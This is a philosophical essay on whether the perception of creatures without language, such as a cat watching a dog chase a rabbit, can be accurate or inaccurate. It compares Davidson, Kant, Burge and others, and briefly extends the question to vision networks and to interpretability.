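# Can perception without language be accurate or inaccurate? How to judge it in animals and in AI systems

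## The question and the terms it needs

Perception is how animals take in their surroundings through the senses. People ordinarily think it can be right or wrong. For example, it is wrong when a straight stick looks bent where it enters the water. This is little puzzle in adult humans, because they can put what they see into sentences, which are true or false. Philosophers have long argued about whether a creature without language can be right or wrong in the same way, or in some other way. The answer matters to cognitive scientists, who explain much animal behaviour by internal states that stand for things in the world, and to people who study artificial systems that see and act but have no language.

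### A cat, a dog and a rabbit

A cat sits on a garden wall and watches a dog chase a rabbit across the grass below. Its visual system prioritises the dog and the rabbit over everything else in view, which psychologists call selective attention. Automatic routines then follow both animals and register roughly how far away they are and which way they are heading. A sensory procedure is a routine of this kind, which turns stimulation into a state the animal can use for action. These procedures run inside the cat much as digestion does, and the cat does not perform them as a person performs a sum. The cat has no language and no thought of itself.

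Unlike the cat, the dog and the rabbit take part in the chase. The rabbit may need only a state that amounts to "that thing is after me", and the dog one that amounts to "that thing is getting away". Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes indicative content, which informs its recipient, from imperative content, which moves the recipient to bring something about, and notes that some states have both. The dog's state may have both, and the rabbit's could well combine "something is behind me" with "run". The cat has nothing to run from and, for the moment, nothing to catch. If its state presents the chase at all, it has to involve two other animals and a relation between them. The cat is the harder case because we can't settle whether it saw correctly by checking whether it escaped or caught its prey.

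The evidence about real cats is less clear than this example. In *Chasing perception in domestic cats and dogs*, Abdai, Uccheddu and colleagues (2022) showed 30 pet cats two pairs of moving triangles, side by side on a screen. In one pair, a triangle chased the other. The second pair combined the chaser from one chase with the fleeing triangle from another, so the speeds and turns were those of real chases but neither triangle was responding to the other. Each cat saw two ten-second displays. In the first, the cats looked longer at the unrelated pair; during the second, their gaze shifted from that pair towards the chase. The difference in looking time shows that something in the cat distinguishes the two kinds of motion, but not whether the cat sees a chase or something else. Abdai and colleagues suggest that the cats may have seen three or four separate animals, each of them possible prey,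 and that cats, being mostly solitary hunters, probably have little practice at watching a chase from outside.

### Vehicle and content, proximal and distal

A representation, in the sense needed for the cat's case, is an internal state that stands for something and can do so accurately or inaccurately. Many writers use the word more loosely, for anything that carries information. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age, which onlookers can learn from them. But, as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they don't represent anything to the tree.

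The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing. In the cat it would be a pattern of activity in neurons, and in an artificial system perhaps a pattern of activity in one layer of a network. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for producing behaviour. The content is what the representation presents as being the case, for instance that the dog is after the rabbit. *The Contents of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares content in this sense to what a newspaper story conveys, as opposed to what a bucket holds. A physiologist could describe the vehicle by listing which of the cat's cells fire, and how fast, without specifying what they represent. We can therefore talk about the cat's candidate vehicles before knowing whether they have any content.

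A state might be about something proximal, at the sense organ, or something distal, out in the world. The light that reaches the cat's eyes is proximal, while the dog and the rabbit are distal. This distinction is central to the philosopher Tyler Burge's theory of perception. The review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that it matters because the same firing of cells in the retina can have many physically possible causes. For example, a small animal close by and a larger one farther off can cast the same image. A state that merely registers the image therefore differs from a state about the rabbit, even if the rabbit caused both. One sign that a state is about something distal is perceptual constancy, a stable response to one distal property while the proximal stimulation changes.

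### Truth, accuracy and concepts

The sentence "The dog is chasing the rabbit" has a truth-condition, which is what the world must be like for the sentence to be true. A perception may instead have an accuracy condition, which is what the world must be like for the perception to be correct. The world either meets a truth-condition or doesn't, but it can meet an accuracy condition to a degree. Suppose a cat's perceptual state places the dog two metres behind the rabbit when the gap is two and a half metres. The state is inaccurate, but less so than one that places the animals side by side. A state is veridical when the world meets its truth or accuracy condition.

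Terminology varies between authors. Mendelovici reports that David Papineau uses "truth conditions" broadly enough to include conditions of accuracy. Burge gives perceptions "veridicality conditions", which resemble truth conditions but do not require the form of a whole statement. The stock example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, is "that red sphere", a phrase that picks something out and attributes a colour and a shape to it. The phrase can get the colour wrong even though it is not a sentence. Philosophers still dispute whether perception ever has sentence-like content. Crane, in *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, denies that experiences must have such content because they can be accurate or inaccurate. Kalpokas (2020), in *Perception as a propositional attitude*, finds Crane's arguments unconvincing.

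The "two metres" in the example is the describer's measurement, since the cat has no units of length. If the cat's state still presents a definite gap, it has nonconceptual content, which is content a creature can have without the concepts needed to state it. Christopher Peacocke makes the same observation about people, who usually see how far away a thing is without seeing the distance in inches or centimetres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nonconceptual Mental Content* discusses his work.

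How much of the cat's perception is nonconceptual depends on what it takes to have a concept. Gareth Evans proposed a demanding standard, the generality constraint, on which a thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Extended naturally to relations, the constraint implies that a cat with the concepts of dog, rabbit and chasing could also think of the rabbit chasing the dog. Few people would credit a cat with that ability just because it watched a dog chase a rabbit. On a much weaker standard, having the concept of a rabbit only requires telling rabbits from the rest of the scene and acting on them suitably, so the cat may have the concept. The cat's ability to follow the two animals does not decide between these standards. Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller, for example, argue that the early visual processes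 that attend to objects and track them work upwards from the stimulus without using concepts.

### Representing, being conscious, being self-conscious

To represent the chase, the cat needs a state that stands for it. Being conscious of the chase also requires experience, meaning that there is something it is like for the cat to see the dog run. Self-consciousness further requires the ability to think of oneself as oneself and of one's states as one's own. People arguing about animals often switch between these ideas, usually without saying so.

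Representation and consciousness may each occur without the other. In an interview published as *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge holds that much of perception is unconscious and too fast for introspection, and that pains and tickles, though felt, are not in themselves accurate or inaccurate. On his view, felt qualities are like sounds that mean nothing until someone uses them to stand for something. His view of pain is contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mental Representation*, the felt character of pain reduces to the representation of a disturbance in some region of the body, which would mean that even a pain could be inaccurate. On either view, inferring that the cat is conscious from the fact that it represents the chase, or the reverse, requires a further premise linking the two.

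Perception has a point of view, which makes it easy to read self-consciousness into the cat's case. Peacocke specifies the content of a perception by the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that would make the perception correct. The origin and axes of that space are centred on the perceiver's body. For the cat, the dog is below and to the left. The cat's body fixes what "left" means, but it does not follow that the cat thinks about its body or itself. Even the "me" in the rabbit's "that thing is after me" might mean only that something is closing in on the place from which the rabbit sees. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes how José Luis Bermúdez uses nonconceptual content to explore primitive forms of self-consciousness that need no language. Anyone who adopts that wider usage will find self-consciousness in more animals. The cat on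 the wall is stipulated to lack self-consciousness in a narrower sense, the ability to think of itself as itself.

### Being wrong, breaking down and having no state at all

Suppose the dog and the rabbit are both running from a grass fire, but the cat's state presents the dog as chasing the rabbit. The cat's eyes and brain are working as they usually do, yet its state misrepresents the scene because the state's content doesn't match the world. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses a similar error, in which a person sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper is the target, the thing the person's state is aimed at on that occasion. The content is *cat*, and the error is the mismatch between the two. In the garden, the target is two animals running from a fire and the content is a chase.

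A cat with a detached retina has a different problem. Its eye has malfunctioned, so it still has a function but can no longer perform it, just as a diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. The damage may lead to a wrong state, a vague one or none, but the retina itself is not mistaken about the rabbit. Errors can also occur without a malfunction. A person who unwittingly looks into a mirror may seem to see a red fish in front of her when the fish is behind her, even though her eyes are working properly. Josefa Toribio coins "mindless misrepresentation" for errors in a system that is working properly but can't be held responsible for them, and reserves "cognitive error" for a fuller kind. If the cat by the grass fire is wrong, "mindless misrepresentation" is probably the better term for its error.

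A sleeping cat has no state about the scene, so it cannot be wrong about it. The same is true, less obviously, of a cat whose eyes are open and whose ears twitch at movement, but in which nothing stands for a dog or a rabbit. The twitch might mislead a passer-by into thinking that the cat had noticed the chase, but that does not make the twitch inaccurate. Similarly, a car in the driveway is not wrong about anything, even if it misleads someone into thinking that a neighbour is home (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

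To an observer across the garden, these cats may seem to behave alike, because none acts as one would expect of an animal that had seen what was happening. The observer can rarely tell from behaviour on one occasion which failure occurred.

### What there is to decide

The question is whether the cat's state can be veridical or non-veridical, given that the cat has neither language nor self-consciousness. Martínez divides such questions into whether a state is a representation at all and, if so, what its content is. Some serious philosophers, including Charles Travis, answer no to the first question. Travis holds that seeing only presents a perceiver with part of the environment, and that error arises only when the perceiver takes that part to be a certain way. On this view, a cat that cannot take things to be any way has no way to make an error. Burge, by contrast, holds that perceptual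 states have their own veridicality conditions, which do not depend on propositional thought.

The other question is what a machine without language would need for its perception to be accurate or inaccurate. A camera on the same wall could be connected to a network that its builders trained, without any text, to follow moving animals. An engineer who inspects the network's activity may read "dog chasing rabbit" off it and call the network wrong when there is no chase, but the error may be in the engineer's reading. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post about interpreting the internal states of AI systems, raises this problem for accounts that explain representation by how much statistical information a state carries. A state should be wrong by the system's own standards, not merely by an interpreter's. The post's example is a large language model, a program that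 predicts the next piece of a text, which may be predicting perfectly well while an outsider calls one of its states mistaken. The same problem applies to the cat, since a human observer's reading of its brain would not, by itself, make the cat wrong either.

Anyone judging a case of this kind should settle the standard before examining the animal. They should first decide whether language or self-consciousness is a precondition, and then whether the measure is truth, accuracy or usefulness. The next question is whether the state concerns things in the world or only stimulation at the sense organ. If it concerns things, the judge can ask whether it picks out two animals and presents one as fleeing the other, and then what exactly its content is, because a state with no settled content cannot be wrong. The judge should count how many of the animal's skills produce, use or correct the state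 only after answering these questions, and then ask whether the number affects the verdict. An artificial system should face the same tests in the same order, and what it would need to qualify depends on the results.

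## Deciding whether language or self-consciousness is required

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher (1917–2003), argued that only creatures with language have beliefs. Immanuel Kant, and after him Wilfrid Sellars and John McDowell in the twentieth century, tied the perception of objects to concepts and self-consciousness. The cat on the wall has neither language nor self-consciousness. If either is required for all perception, the cat's state can't be right or wrong, and the remaining tests don't apply to it. But both lines of argument start from belief or knowledge, and each needs a further step to support a conclusion about perception.

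### Davidson's route from belief to language

Davidson's argument concerns propositional attitudes, such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case. He made it mainly in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). "Rational Animals" discusses an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought an onlooker could rightly say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

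Davidson gave two reasons to doubt that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. First, the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but nothing in the dog's behaviour favours either description. Second, a belief about a tree requires other beliefs, for example that trees grow, need water and can burn. No particular list is compulsory, but we have no reason to say that a creature with none of these beliefs has a belief about a tree.

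Davidson accepted that these doubts do not prove that thought needs language. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, explains why they couldn't. Beliefs may have finely distinguished contents, and sentences certainly do, but it doesn't follow that only a creature with sentences can have such contents. Davidson's main argument, as Roskies reconstructs it, runs as follows:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
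2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. Therefore, a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

Davidson supports the second premise with an example about surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, in his sense, he must notice that his belief was false, and for that he needs the idea of a belief as something that may fail to match the facts. He could be startled without that idea. Davidson claims that a creature with no beliefs about beliefs has no beliefs at all, but he does not claim that people reflect on every belief they hold.

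The third premise rests on what Davidson calls triangulation. In *Externalisms*, he imagines watching a lioness stalk a gazelle. He takes the gazelle to be the object of the lioness's attention because each animal changes course in response to the other. But he has picked out the gazelle himself from among the causes of her behaviour, which include nearer ones such as the light on her retinas. If a second lioness joins the hunt, the choice depends less on him, because the lionesses do not share retinas or brain activity, and the gazelle is the cause their responses have in common. If their responses then diverge, he can say that one of them has made an error. For the lionesses to recognise the error themselves, each must at least watch the other's reactions to the gazelle.

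Davidson considers this triangle necessary for thought but not sufficient, because the creatures must also communicate in language. He admits this answer is unhelpful, since anything with language already has thought. A teacher's corrections make it possible for a learner to acquire the idea of error, but he writes that how the learner acquires it is "probably beyond our powers to tell".

Davidson treats machines the same way. Someone who knows nothing about a heat-seeking missile might reasonably explain its path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The explanation would be false, because the desire belonged to the missile's designers. Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) summarises his related objection to Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Davidson objected that an interpreter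 who sees only the answers cannot observe what in the world causes them. In his view, a system's words mean something only if the system has a history of dealing with other speakers and with objects.

Davidson's argument may not rule out thought in animals. Couto (2022) reads him as a sceptic who holds that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language has thoughts. In support, she cites "Thought and Talk", where Davidson says he has offered a proposal that readers need not accept. On her reading, the sentence "the cat believes that the dog is chasing the rabbit" may help us predict what the cat does, and may even be true, but no observation of the cat would establish it.

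### Whether the owner of an error must be able to recognise it

The meaning of Davidson's second premise depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. On a strict reading, it takes the ability to attribute false beliefs to other people, which most developmental psychologists think children acquire at about four. Roskies points out that children of two and three already tell people what they want and think, so on this reading they would have beliefs without the concept of belief, and the second premise would be false. Some psychologists, including Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, have reported signs that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are right, the third premise is false instead.

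Davidson probably had a weaker reading in mind, on which having the concept of belief means understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies argues that infants have this too, and she cites Karen Wynn's experiments with five-month-olds. Wynn put a toy behind a screen while the infant watched, then added another. When the screen came down, infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Roskies interprets the longer looking as surprise, which the infants show without having language.

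Wynn's result is weaker evidence against Davidson than Roskies takes it to be. Longer looking shows that the outcome didn't fit something the infant had retained, but Davidson could say that the infant was startled and had no thought about its own earlier belief. For the question about perception, though, the experiment doesn't need to show that the infant had such a thought. If the infant retained a state that presented two toys behind the screen, that state was wrong when there was only one, whether or not the infant could think of it as wrong.

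So the fact that a state can be false does not by itself entail that its owner can grasp that it is false. That step needs an argument, and Davidson gives one. Suppose a creature responds in the same way to cows and to fake cows. Davidson points out that there is nothing wrong with a category that includes both, so the creature may have been sorting things by whether they are cow-shaped rather than mistaking a fake for a cow. He thinks that without an account of what makes the response a mistake, all we have is a disposition to respond.

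This is a serious demand, and any account of what the cat's perceptual state is about has to meet it. But Davidson has shown only that errors need a standard, not that the standard must come from the creature's own grasp of error. It might come from what the state is for, or from how the rest of the animal uses it. The creature's grasp of error is also an odd source for the standard, because to think "that may not really be a cow", a creature must already be thinking of cows, as opposed to cow-shaped things in general. Davidson could reply that grasping error and thinking of cows arise together and that neither explains the other, but then the concept of error has not explained how the thought came to be about cows.

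*Donald Davidson*, a Florida State University teaching note on Davidson's essay, has an example that helps separate belief from perception. The hammer orchid has a lip that resembles a female wasp, and male wasps try to mate with it. According to the note, the male has no mistaken belief because it has no belief at all and "just does what it does". That may well be right, but the wasp's visual state could still present a female where there is only a flower. It could also present only a certain shape and colour, and do so accurately. We would have to study the wasp's vision to find out which, since its lack of belief would not settle the matter.

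Another difficulty with triangulation, raised by Roskies, is that I can compare my reaction with yours only if I already take you to be part of the world outside me. If so, a creature needs some perception of outside things before it can triangulate. The lionesses in Davidson's own example have to see each other and the gazelle. He can describe this seeing as mere discrimination, which is reacting differently to different things. But he would then need a reason to say that discrimination is never accurate or inaccurate, and his premises about belief don't provide one.

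### Kant's requirement, and what Sellars and McDowell made of it

Kant divided the mind's contribution to knowledge between two faculties. Sensibility supplies intuitions, which are immediate representations of particular things, and the understanding supplies concepts. A much-discussed passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* connects the two. McLear's *Animals and Objectivity* sets out the passage's argument in three premises. The first is that cognition consists in a definite relation between representations and an object, the second is that an object is something whose concept unites the many elements of an intuition, and the third is that uniting representations requires a single consciousness that combines them. Kant concludes that this unity of consciousness alone relates representations to an object.

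The cat in the garden takes in a brown shape, rapid movement and the sound of barking. Something must unite these as appearances of one dog. On Kant's account, a person does this by bringing them under a concept, in a consciousness that can recognise all of them as its own. The cat cannot do this. If this is the only way to perceive a dog, the cat has sensations caused by the dog but does not perceive it.

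How far this conclusion reaches depends on the premise about objects. Kant's notions of an object and of experience are both demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kantian Conceptualism/Nonconceptualism* (2020), experience in his technical sense connects perceptions by means of categories such as substance and cause. The cat probably doesn't perceive the dog as a substance that stands in causal relations, but it may still perceive the dog as being behind the rabbit. McLear reserves "objectual" for representation that meets Kant's full standard, and he argues that a state can fall short of it and still be objective in other ways.

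Sellars's requirement concerns knowledge. *The Myth of the Given and the Grip of the Given* (Hanna, 2011) quotes a passage in which Sellars holds that to call a state knowledge is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. On this view, bare sensory input can't justify anything, and Sellars called the idea that it can the Myth of the Given. McDowell developed this into a view about perceptual experience. He argues, in outline, that experience gives people reasons for their beliefs, that only something with conceptual content can give a reason, and that experience must therefore have conceptual content.

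Even if this argument is sound, it starts from the fact that people who look at the lawn are entitled to believe that a dog is there. The cat is not known to form such beliefs. If it has no beliefs, its perception has none to justify, and nothing follows about what its perception must be like. McDowell's wording, as Hanna quotes it, is compatible with this. He says that people share sensibility, a capacity to respond differently to different features of the environment, with animals that lack reason. But he denies that sensibility alone can make things available for cognition "that draws on the subject's rational powers".

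A follower of McDowell may answer that an animal's sensibility consists only of responding differently to different things, and that a response can be useful or useless but not accurate. The argument about reasons doesn't support this further claim, and Hanna rejects it outright. He thinks McDowell's criticism applies to a view of sensation as raw material waiting for concepts to structure it, which believers in nonconceptual content need not hold. On Hanna's own account, nonconceptual content represents where a thing is and what it does over time, "if not always perfectly accurately", to guide the animal's movements. He also ties this content to consciousness and desire, so a judge who used his definition would have to settle questions about the cat's consciousness and desires that don't need answering to decide whether its perception can be accurate.

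### What Kant allowed animals

Kant's remarks about animals fit badly with the strict reading of his argument. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* he says that animals act on representations and are not the machines Descartes supposed them to be. The *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook based on his teaching, says that animals are acquainted with objects but do not cognize them. In a 1789 letter to Marcus Herz, he allows that an animal might be conscious of single representations but not of their unity. Golob, in *What Do Animals See?*, warns against relying heavily on the *Jäsche Logic* because of its origin, but finds similar remarks elsewhere.

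Conceptualists hold that intuitions relate to objects only through concepts. They can cite the passage about unity and another in which Kant places even perception under the categories. They can say that an animal's sensations merely modify its own state and are not about anything further. Nonconceptualists can cite another of Kant's letters, quoted by Golob, in which Kant assigns to judgment the task of turning a concept into cognition of an object, but not the task of referring an intuition to an object in general. Golob concludes that Kant's animals probably perceive particular things in space and time, and that their visual states are about those things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the significance of Kant's remarks on animals is still disputed.

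McLear distinguishes several senses of "objective", which makes the dispute easier to apply to a real animal. In one sense, a representation is objective if it has correctness conditions at all. In another, it is objective if merely having it isn't enough to make it correct. In the most demanding sense, the subject must be able to state the condition that its representation meets and know that it meets it. The cat certainly fails that last requirement. But if its state represents that the dog is behind the rabbit, the state is objective in the first two senses, because it is correct only if the dog is behind the rabbit, and being in the state doesn't make that true.

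This reading does not establish that the cat's perception can be accurate or inaccurate. Kant held that judgments are true or false and intuitions are neither, so even if the nonconceptualist is right that Kant's cat perceives the dog, its perception would lack a truth-condition. McLear's distinctions allow for accuracy without truth, but Kant did not say that an animal's intuition is accurate, so appealing to his authority settles little. The dispute does show that even within a broadly Kantian theory, acquaintance with things may be possible without self-conscious cognition of them.

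### Burge's charge of over-intellectualising

Burge thinks many philosophers made the same mistake about perception, which he calls Individual Representationalism. This is the view that a creature can represent the physical world objectively only if it also represents some of the conditions that make such representation possible. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists P. F. Strawson, Gareth Evans, W. V. Quine and Davidson as the main targets of his *Origins of Objectivity*. These philosophers disagree about which conditions matter. Candidates include the difference between how things are and how they seem, and the idea of objects that continue to exist when nobody perceives them.

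Burge replies that a creature can meet a condition without representing it. A falling cat lands on its feet in accordance with the laws of motion without having any thoughts about those laws. Its perception may likewise depend on there being a difference between appearance and reality without the cat having any idea of that difference. According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), this is how Burge explains why perception is so widespread among animals. If perception also required an idea of the difference, it would be doubtful that infants or animals perceive objects at all. Burge takes this as a reason to reject the requirement, because both common sense and the psychology of perception hold that they do.

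Golob notes that a cat adjusts its leap as the mouse moves, and quotes Burge's remark that views of the conceptualist kind look "empirically refuted". The adjusted leap seems to support Burge, but it does not refute those views by itself. McLear recalls a thought experiment by the eighteenth-century philosopher Condillac about a statue whose only sense is smell. Its sensations might change reliably with its surroundings without presenting anything as outside it. A conceptualist can say that the cat's sensations are like the statue's but far more complicated, and that this is enough to steer a leap. Burge needs evidence that vision in animals does more than this, and he finds it in perceptual constancy, which will have to be examined under the test for distal content. Olin (2016), in *Burge on perception and sensation*, argues that Burge, despite his wide reading in the science, has not secured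 the distinction between perception and mere sensation.

Davidson complained in *Externalisms* that Burge gave no serious account of error. Burge's earlier work fixed the content of a perceptual belief by its normal cause, and Davidson asked which cause that was, since the chain of causes runs from the nerve endings back to the beginning of the universe. But Davidson was responding to a 1988 paper, and Burge's later theory gives perceptual states their own conditions for being accurate. The later theory can still fairly be tested against the complaint, but the complaint can't show that it fails.

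I think Burge's critics have a better reply if they ask whose error it is. Vision scientists may need to describe a state in the cat's visual system as inaccurate to explain why the cat misjudged a jump. But the standard of accuracy then seems to belong to the scientists and their theory, since the cat has no view of its own that it could find to be mistaken. Davidson's story about the lionesses makes the same point. An onlooker can easily say that one of them has gone wrong, but it is hard to explain how the lionesses themselves could grasp the difference between being right and being wrong.

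The reply works against the claim that the cat is responsible for its error, as a careless witness would be, but it is much weaker against the claim that the cat's perception can be inaccurate. Suppose that a state in the cat guides its jump, that the jump falls short because the state represents the wall as nearer than it is, and that no other description of the state explains the miss as well. In that case, scientists discovered the mismatch and did not create it by describing it. Burge's view of the case would be defeated if another description explained the miss equally well without mentioning accuracy. Whether one does depends on particular explanations in vision science, and no general claim about language or self-consciousness can settle it.

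Naomi Eilan's *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* offers what its subtitle calls a relational response to Burge. Relational theories treat seeing as a relation between a perceiver and the thing seen, and usually deny that it consists in having a content. A relational theorist can therefore agree with Burge that animals perceive objects and still reject his account of how their perceptions could be accurate. This objection is close to Charles Travis's. It applies to human seeing as much as to the cat's, so it gives no reason to think that accuracy requires language.

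### Monkeys that decline hard trials

Experiments on uncertainty monitoring bear on whether an animal can be sensitive to its own likely errors without having the concept of error, a possibility that Davidson's argument leaves little room for. In *The uncertain response in humans and animals* (1997), David Smith and colleagues trained two rhesus monkeys to judge whether a box on a screen was dense (2,950 lit dots) or sparse (any fewer). Correct answers earned food and wrong ones led to a delay. The monkeys could also decline a trial and move on to an easy one. They did this mostly when the number of dots was close to the boundary, where they often made mistakes. Human volunteers showed a very similar pattern.

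A simpler explanation is association. Near the boundary, both answers had often led to a delay, so a monkey could learn to decline those displays as it would learn to avoid any stimulus with a bad history, without registering anything about its own state. Smith and colleagues later showed that a simple associative model reproduces the pattern. The model gives declining a constant low attraction, which exceeds that of the other two answers near the boundary because theirs is weakest there.

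Later designs made this explanation harder to maintain. In 2006 Smith, Michael Beran and colleagues withheld all feedback until a monkey had finished a block of four trials, then delivered the rewards and delays out of order. The monkey could no longer match an outcome to the display that had earned it, yet at least one monkey still declined the difficult trials. Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001) tested memory instead. Two monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a test on it or accept a guaranteed but less attractive reward. They had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to those pictures. Both were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they could not decline. When Hampton occasionally left out the original picture, they declined more often.

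Hampton's monkeys were evidently responding to something that varied with how well they remembered, which may have been just the strength of the memory. Peter Carruthers (2008) argues that such results can be explained by states about the world, held with different strengths, together with a desire for food and a dislike of delays. On his account, a monkey that leans only weakly towards both "dense" and "sparse" will decline the trial without thinking about its own uncertainty. This explanation attributes more to the monkey than a history of rewards, but doesn't require it to have the concept of belief.

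These results don't refute Davidson's position, since he never denied that animals can adjust to failure. Couto discusses a similar case, in which adult vervet monkeys appear to correct young ones that give the wrong alarm call. Davidson's general answer to such cases was that correcting a creature's behaviour does not teach it that the behaviour was incorrect, any more than repairing a bathtub teaches the bathtub not to overflow. The comparison is less convincing for Hampton's monkeys, because nobody corrected them on the trials in question and they acted beforehand on a sign that they were likely to fail.

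The experiments are therefore good evidence that the monkeys are sensitive to likely error, but no evidence that they think of an error as an error. It is less clear how much the experiments show about perception, because the wrong answers in the dot task broke a rule that the experimenters had taught. A monkey that called a nearly dense box "dense" may have seen the box about as accurately as its eyes allowed. An animal also doesn't have to pass such a test for its perceptions to be inaccurate. If the cat misjudges the distance to the rabbit, its state may be just as wrong as a monkey's, even if the cat would never decline a trial.

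### Which verdicts on the cat are at risk

If Davidson's argument succeeds, the cat does not believe that the dog is chasing the rabbit, and it has no hopes or fears about how the chase will end. On Couto's reading, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can establish that the cat has such attitudes. If Sellars is right, the cat doesn't know that there is a dog on the lawn, because it cannot justify anything. If McDowell is right, we can't say that what the cat sees gives it a reason, in his sense, to stay on the wall. If Kant's argument holds on the strict reading, the cat also fails to perceive the dog as an object, in his full sense of the word.

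To reject the claim that the cat's visual state places the dog behind the rabbit, and is accurate if the dog is there, a judge needs another premise. It would have to be that every state with content is a belief, that nothing can present a thing to an animal that lacks concepts, or that a state can be in error only if whoever has it could recognise the error. Davidson and the conceptualists assert such premises, but their arguments about belief and knowledge do not establish them. Burge hasn't shown that the cat's state is accurate or inaccurate either, but he has shown that the cat's lack of language and self-consciousness is a poor reason to stop investigating. The judge can still ask what standard the cat's perception would have to meet.

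## Choosing between truth, accuracy and usefulness as the standard

Suppose the cat's visual state presents a rabbit fleeing from a dog two metres behind it. Nothing so far shows that the state has this content, but assuming it does lets us compare what different standards imply about the cat. Some philosophers hold that a perceptual state is true or false, others that it is accurate or inaccurate without being true or false, and others that it is only suitable or unsuitable for guiding action. A few think that seeing cannot be right or wrong at all.

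### Truth

Gareth Evans thought that perceptual states are true or false. In a 1982 passage that Hutto quotes in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, Evans says that a perceptual experience represents the world in a certain way and so permits a "non-derivative classification as true or false". A weather vane is right or wrong only because people use it to tell the direction of the wind. On Evans's view, a perceptual state can be true or false without anyone interpreting it and without the perceiver forming a belief. He adds that the state must be suitably connected with behaviour and have some power to move the animal to act. The cat on the wall isn't doing anything, but its state could meet this condition if it would make the cat jump down when the chase turned towards the wall.

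Evans thought that a perceiver uses concepts only when making a judgement, so a lack of concepts would not exclude the cat. If the cat is not conscious, that would not exclude it either, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Evans held that information from the senses is unconscious until it reaches a system that thinks and applies concepts.

Truth does not come in degrees, so if it is the standard, a cat that misjudges a gap by half a metre and a cat that sees a dog on an empty lawn both have false states. Crane argues that accuracy can't be the same thing as truth because accuracy does come in degrees. He compares experiences to pictures, which can be more or less accurate but, he says, are not true or false.

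Kalpokas replies that a picture or an experience can have many contents, each of them true or false, and that its accuracy depends on how many are true. Siegel, in *The Contents of Visual Experience*, explains partial accuracy in a similar way. Suppose you seem to see a red cube in front of you and a blue ball to the left. If everything is as it seems except that the ball is black, your experience is right about the cube and the ball's location but wrong about the ball's colour.

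Counting true contents doesn't help with the distance between the dog and the rabbit, because the cat gets only that one thing wrong. Kalpokas discusses a similar case, in which seeing a light brown table as dark brown seems less inaccurate than seeing it as black. He points out that the sentence "The table is dark brown" is likewise closer to the facts than "The table is black", though both are false. So the fact that perception can be more or less accurate does not prove that it is never true or false. But to rank the two errors we need a scale of closeness between colours, or between distances, and truth alone does not provide one.

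Crane's other argument is that we can negate a proposition but not a picture. A painter can paint an empty lawn, but can't paint "it is not the case that a dog is on the lawn". Kalpokas, following Alex Grzankowski, answers that this shows only that pictures can't express negative propositions. They might still express positive ones, and so might the cat's state.

### Accuracy, with maps and pictures for comparison

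A map is accurate only in relation to a particular area, so a good map of York isn't inaccurate just because it doesn't match Leeds. Siegel makes the same point about experiences, which we normally assess against the perceiver's situation. She also distinguishes being free of error from being detailed. A map without footpaths may contain no mistakes, and a cat that doesn't register a dog's collar isn't wrong about it.

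A church symbol on a map combines two things. Its position picks out a particular place, and its shape classifies what stands there. Burge thinks that every perception combines a singular element and a general one in a similar way, as the phrase "that red sphere" does. A perception of the form "that F" is accurate if it meets two conditions:

1. The singular element picks out some particular thing.
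2. That thing is F.

To perceive the chase, the cat would need two singular elements and a relation, roughly "that dog, that rabbit, the rabbit fleeing the dog". If the pursuer is a fox, the cat has picked out an animal but attributed the wrong kind to it. If there is no pursuer, one of the singular elements fails to pick anything out, so the cat has not misidentified any animal.

On Schellenberg's account in *Perceptual Capacities*, this failure can happen because a perceptual capacity has the function of singling out things of a certain type, but a perceiver can use it when no such thing is there. The capacity keeps its function in such cases, just as a heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Schellenberg argues that singling something out does not require concepts, and that infants and non-rational animals can do it.

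Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Burge simply stipulates this structure. In the passage Schwarz quotes, Burge says it follows from a priori considerations about when perceptions are veridical. One of Siegel's examples gives a better reason to accept the singular element. You see a red cube in a mirror without realising the mirror is there. The cube looks orange and seems to be straight ahead. By chance, an orange cube of the same size is hidden behind the mirror, exactly where the reflected cube seems to be. If the content of your experience were just "there is an orange cube straight ahead", the experience would be accurate. Yet you have clearly got both the colour and the location of the cube you are looking at wrong, and we can say so only if the content concerns that cube.

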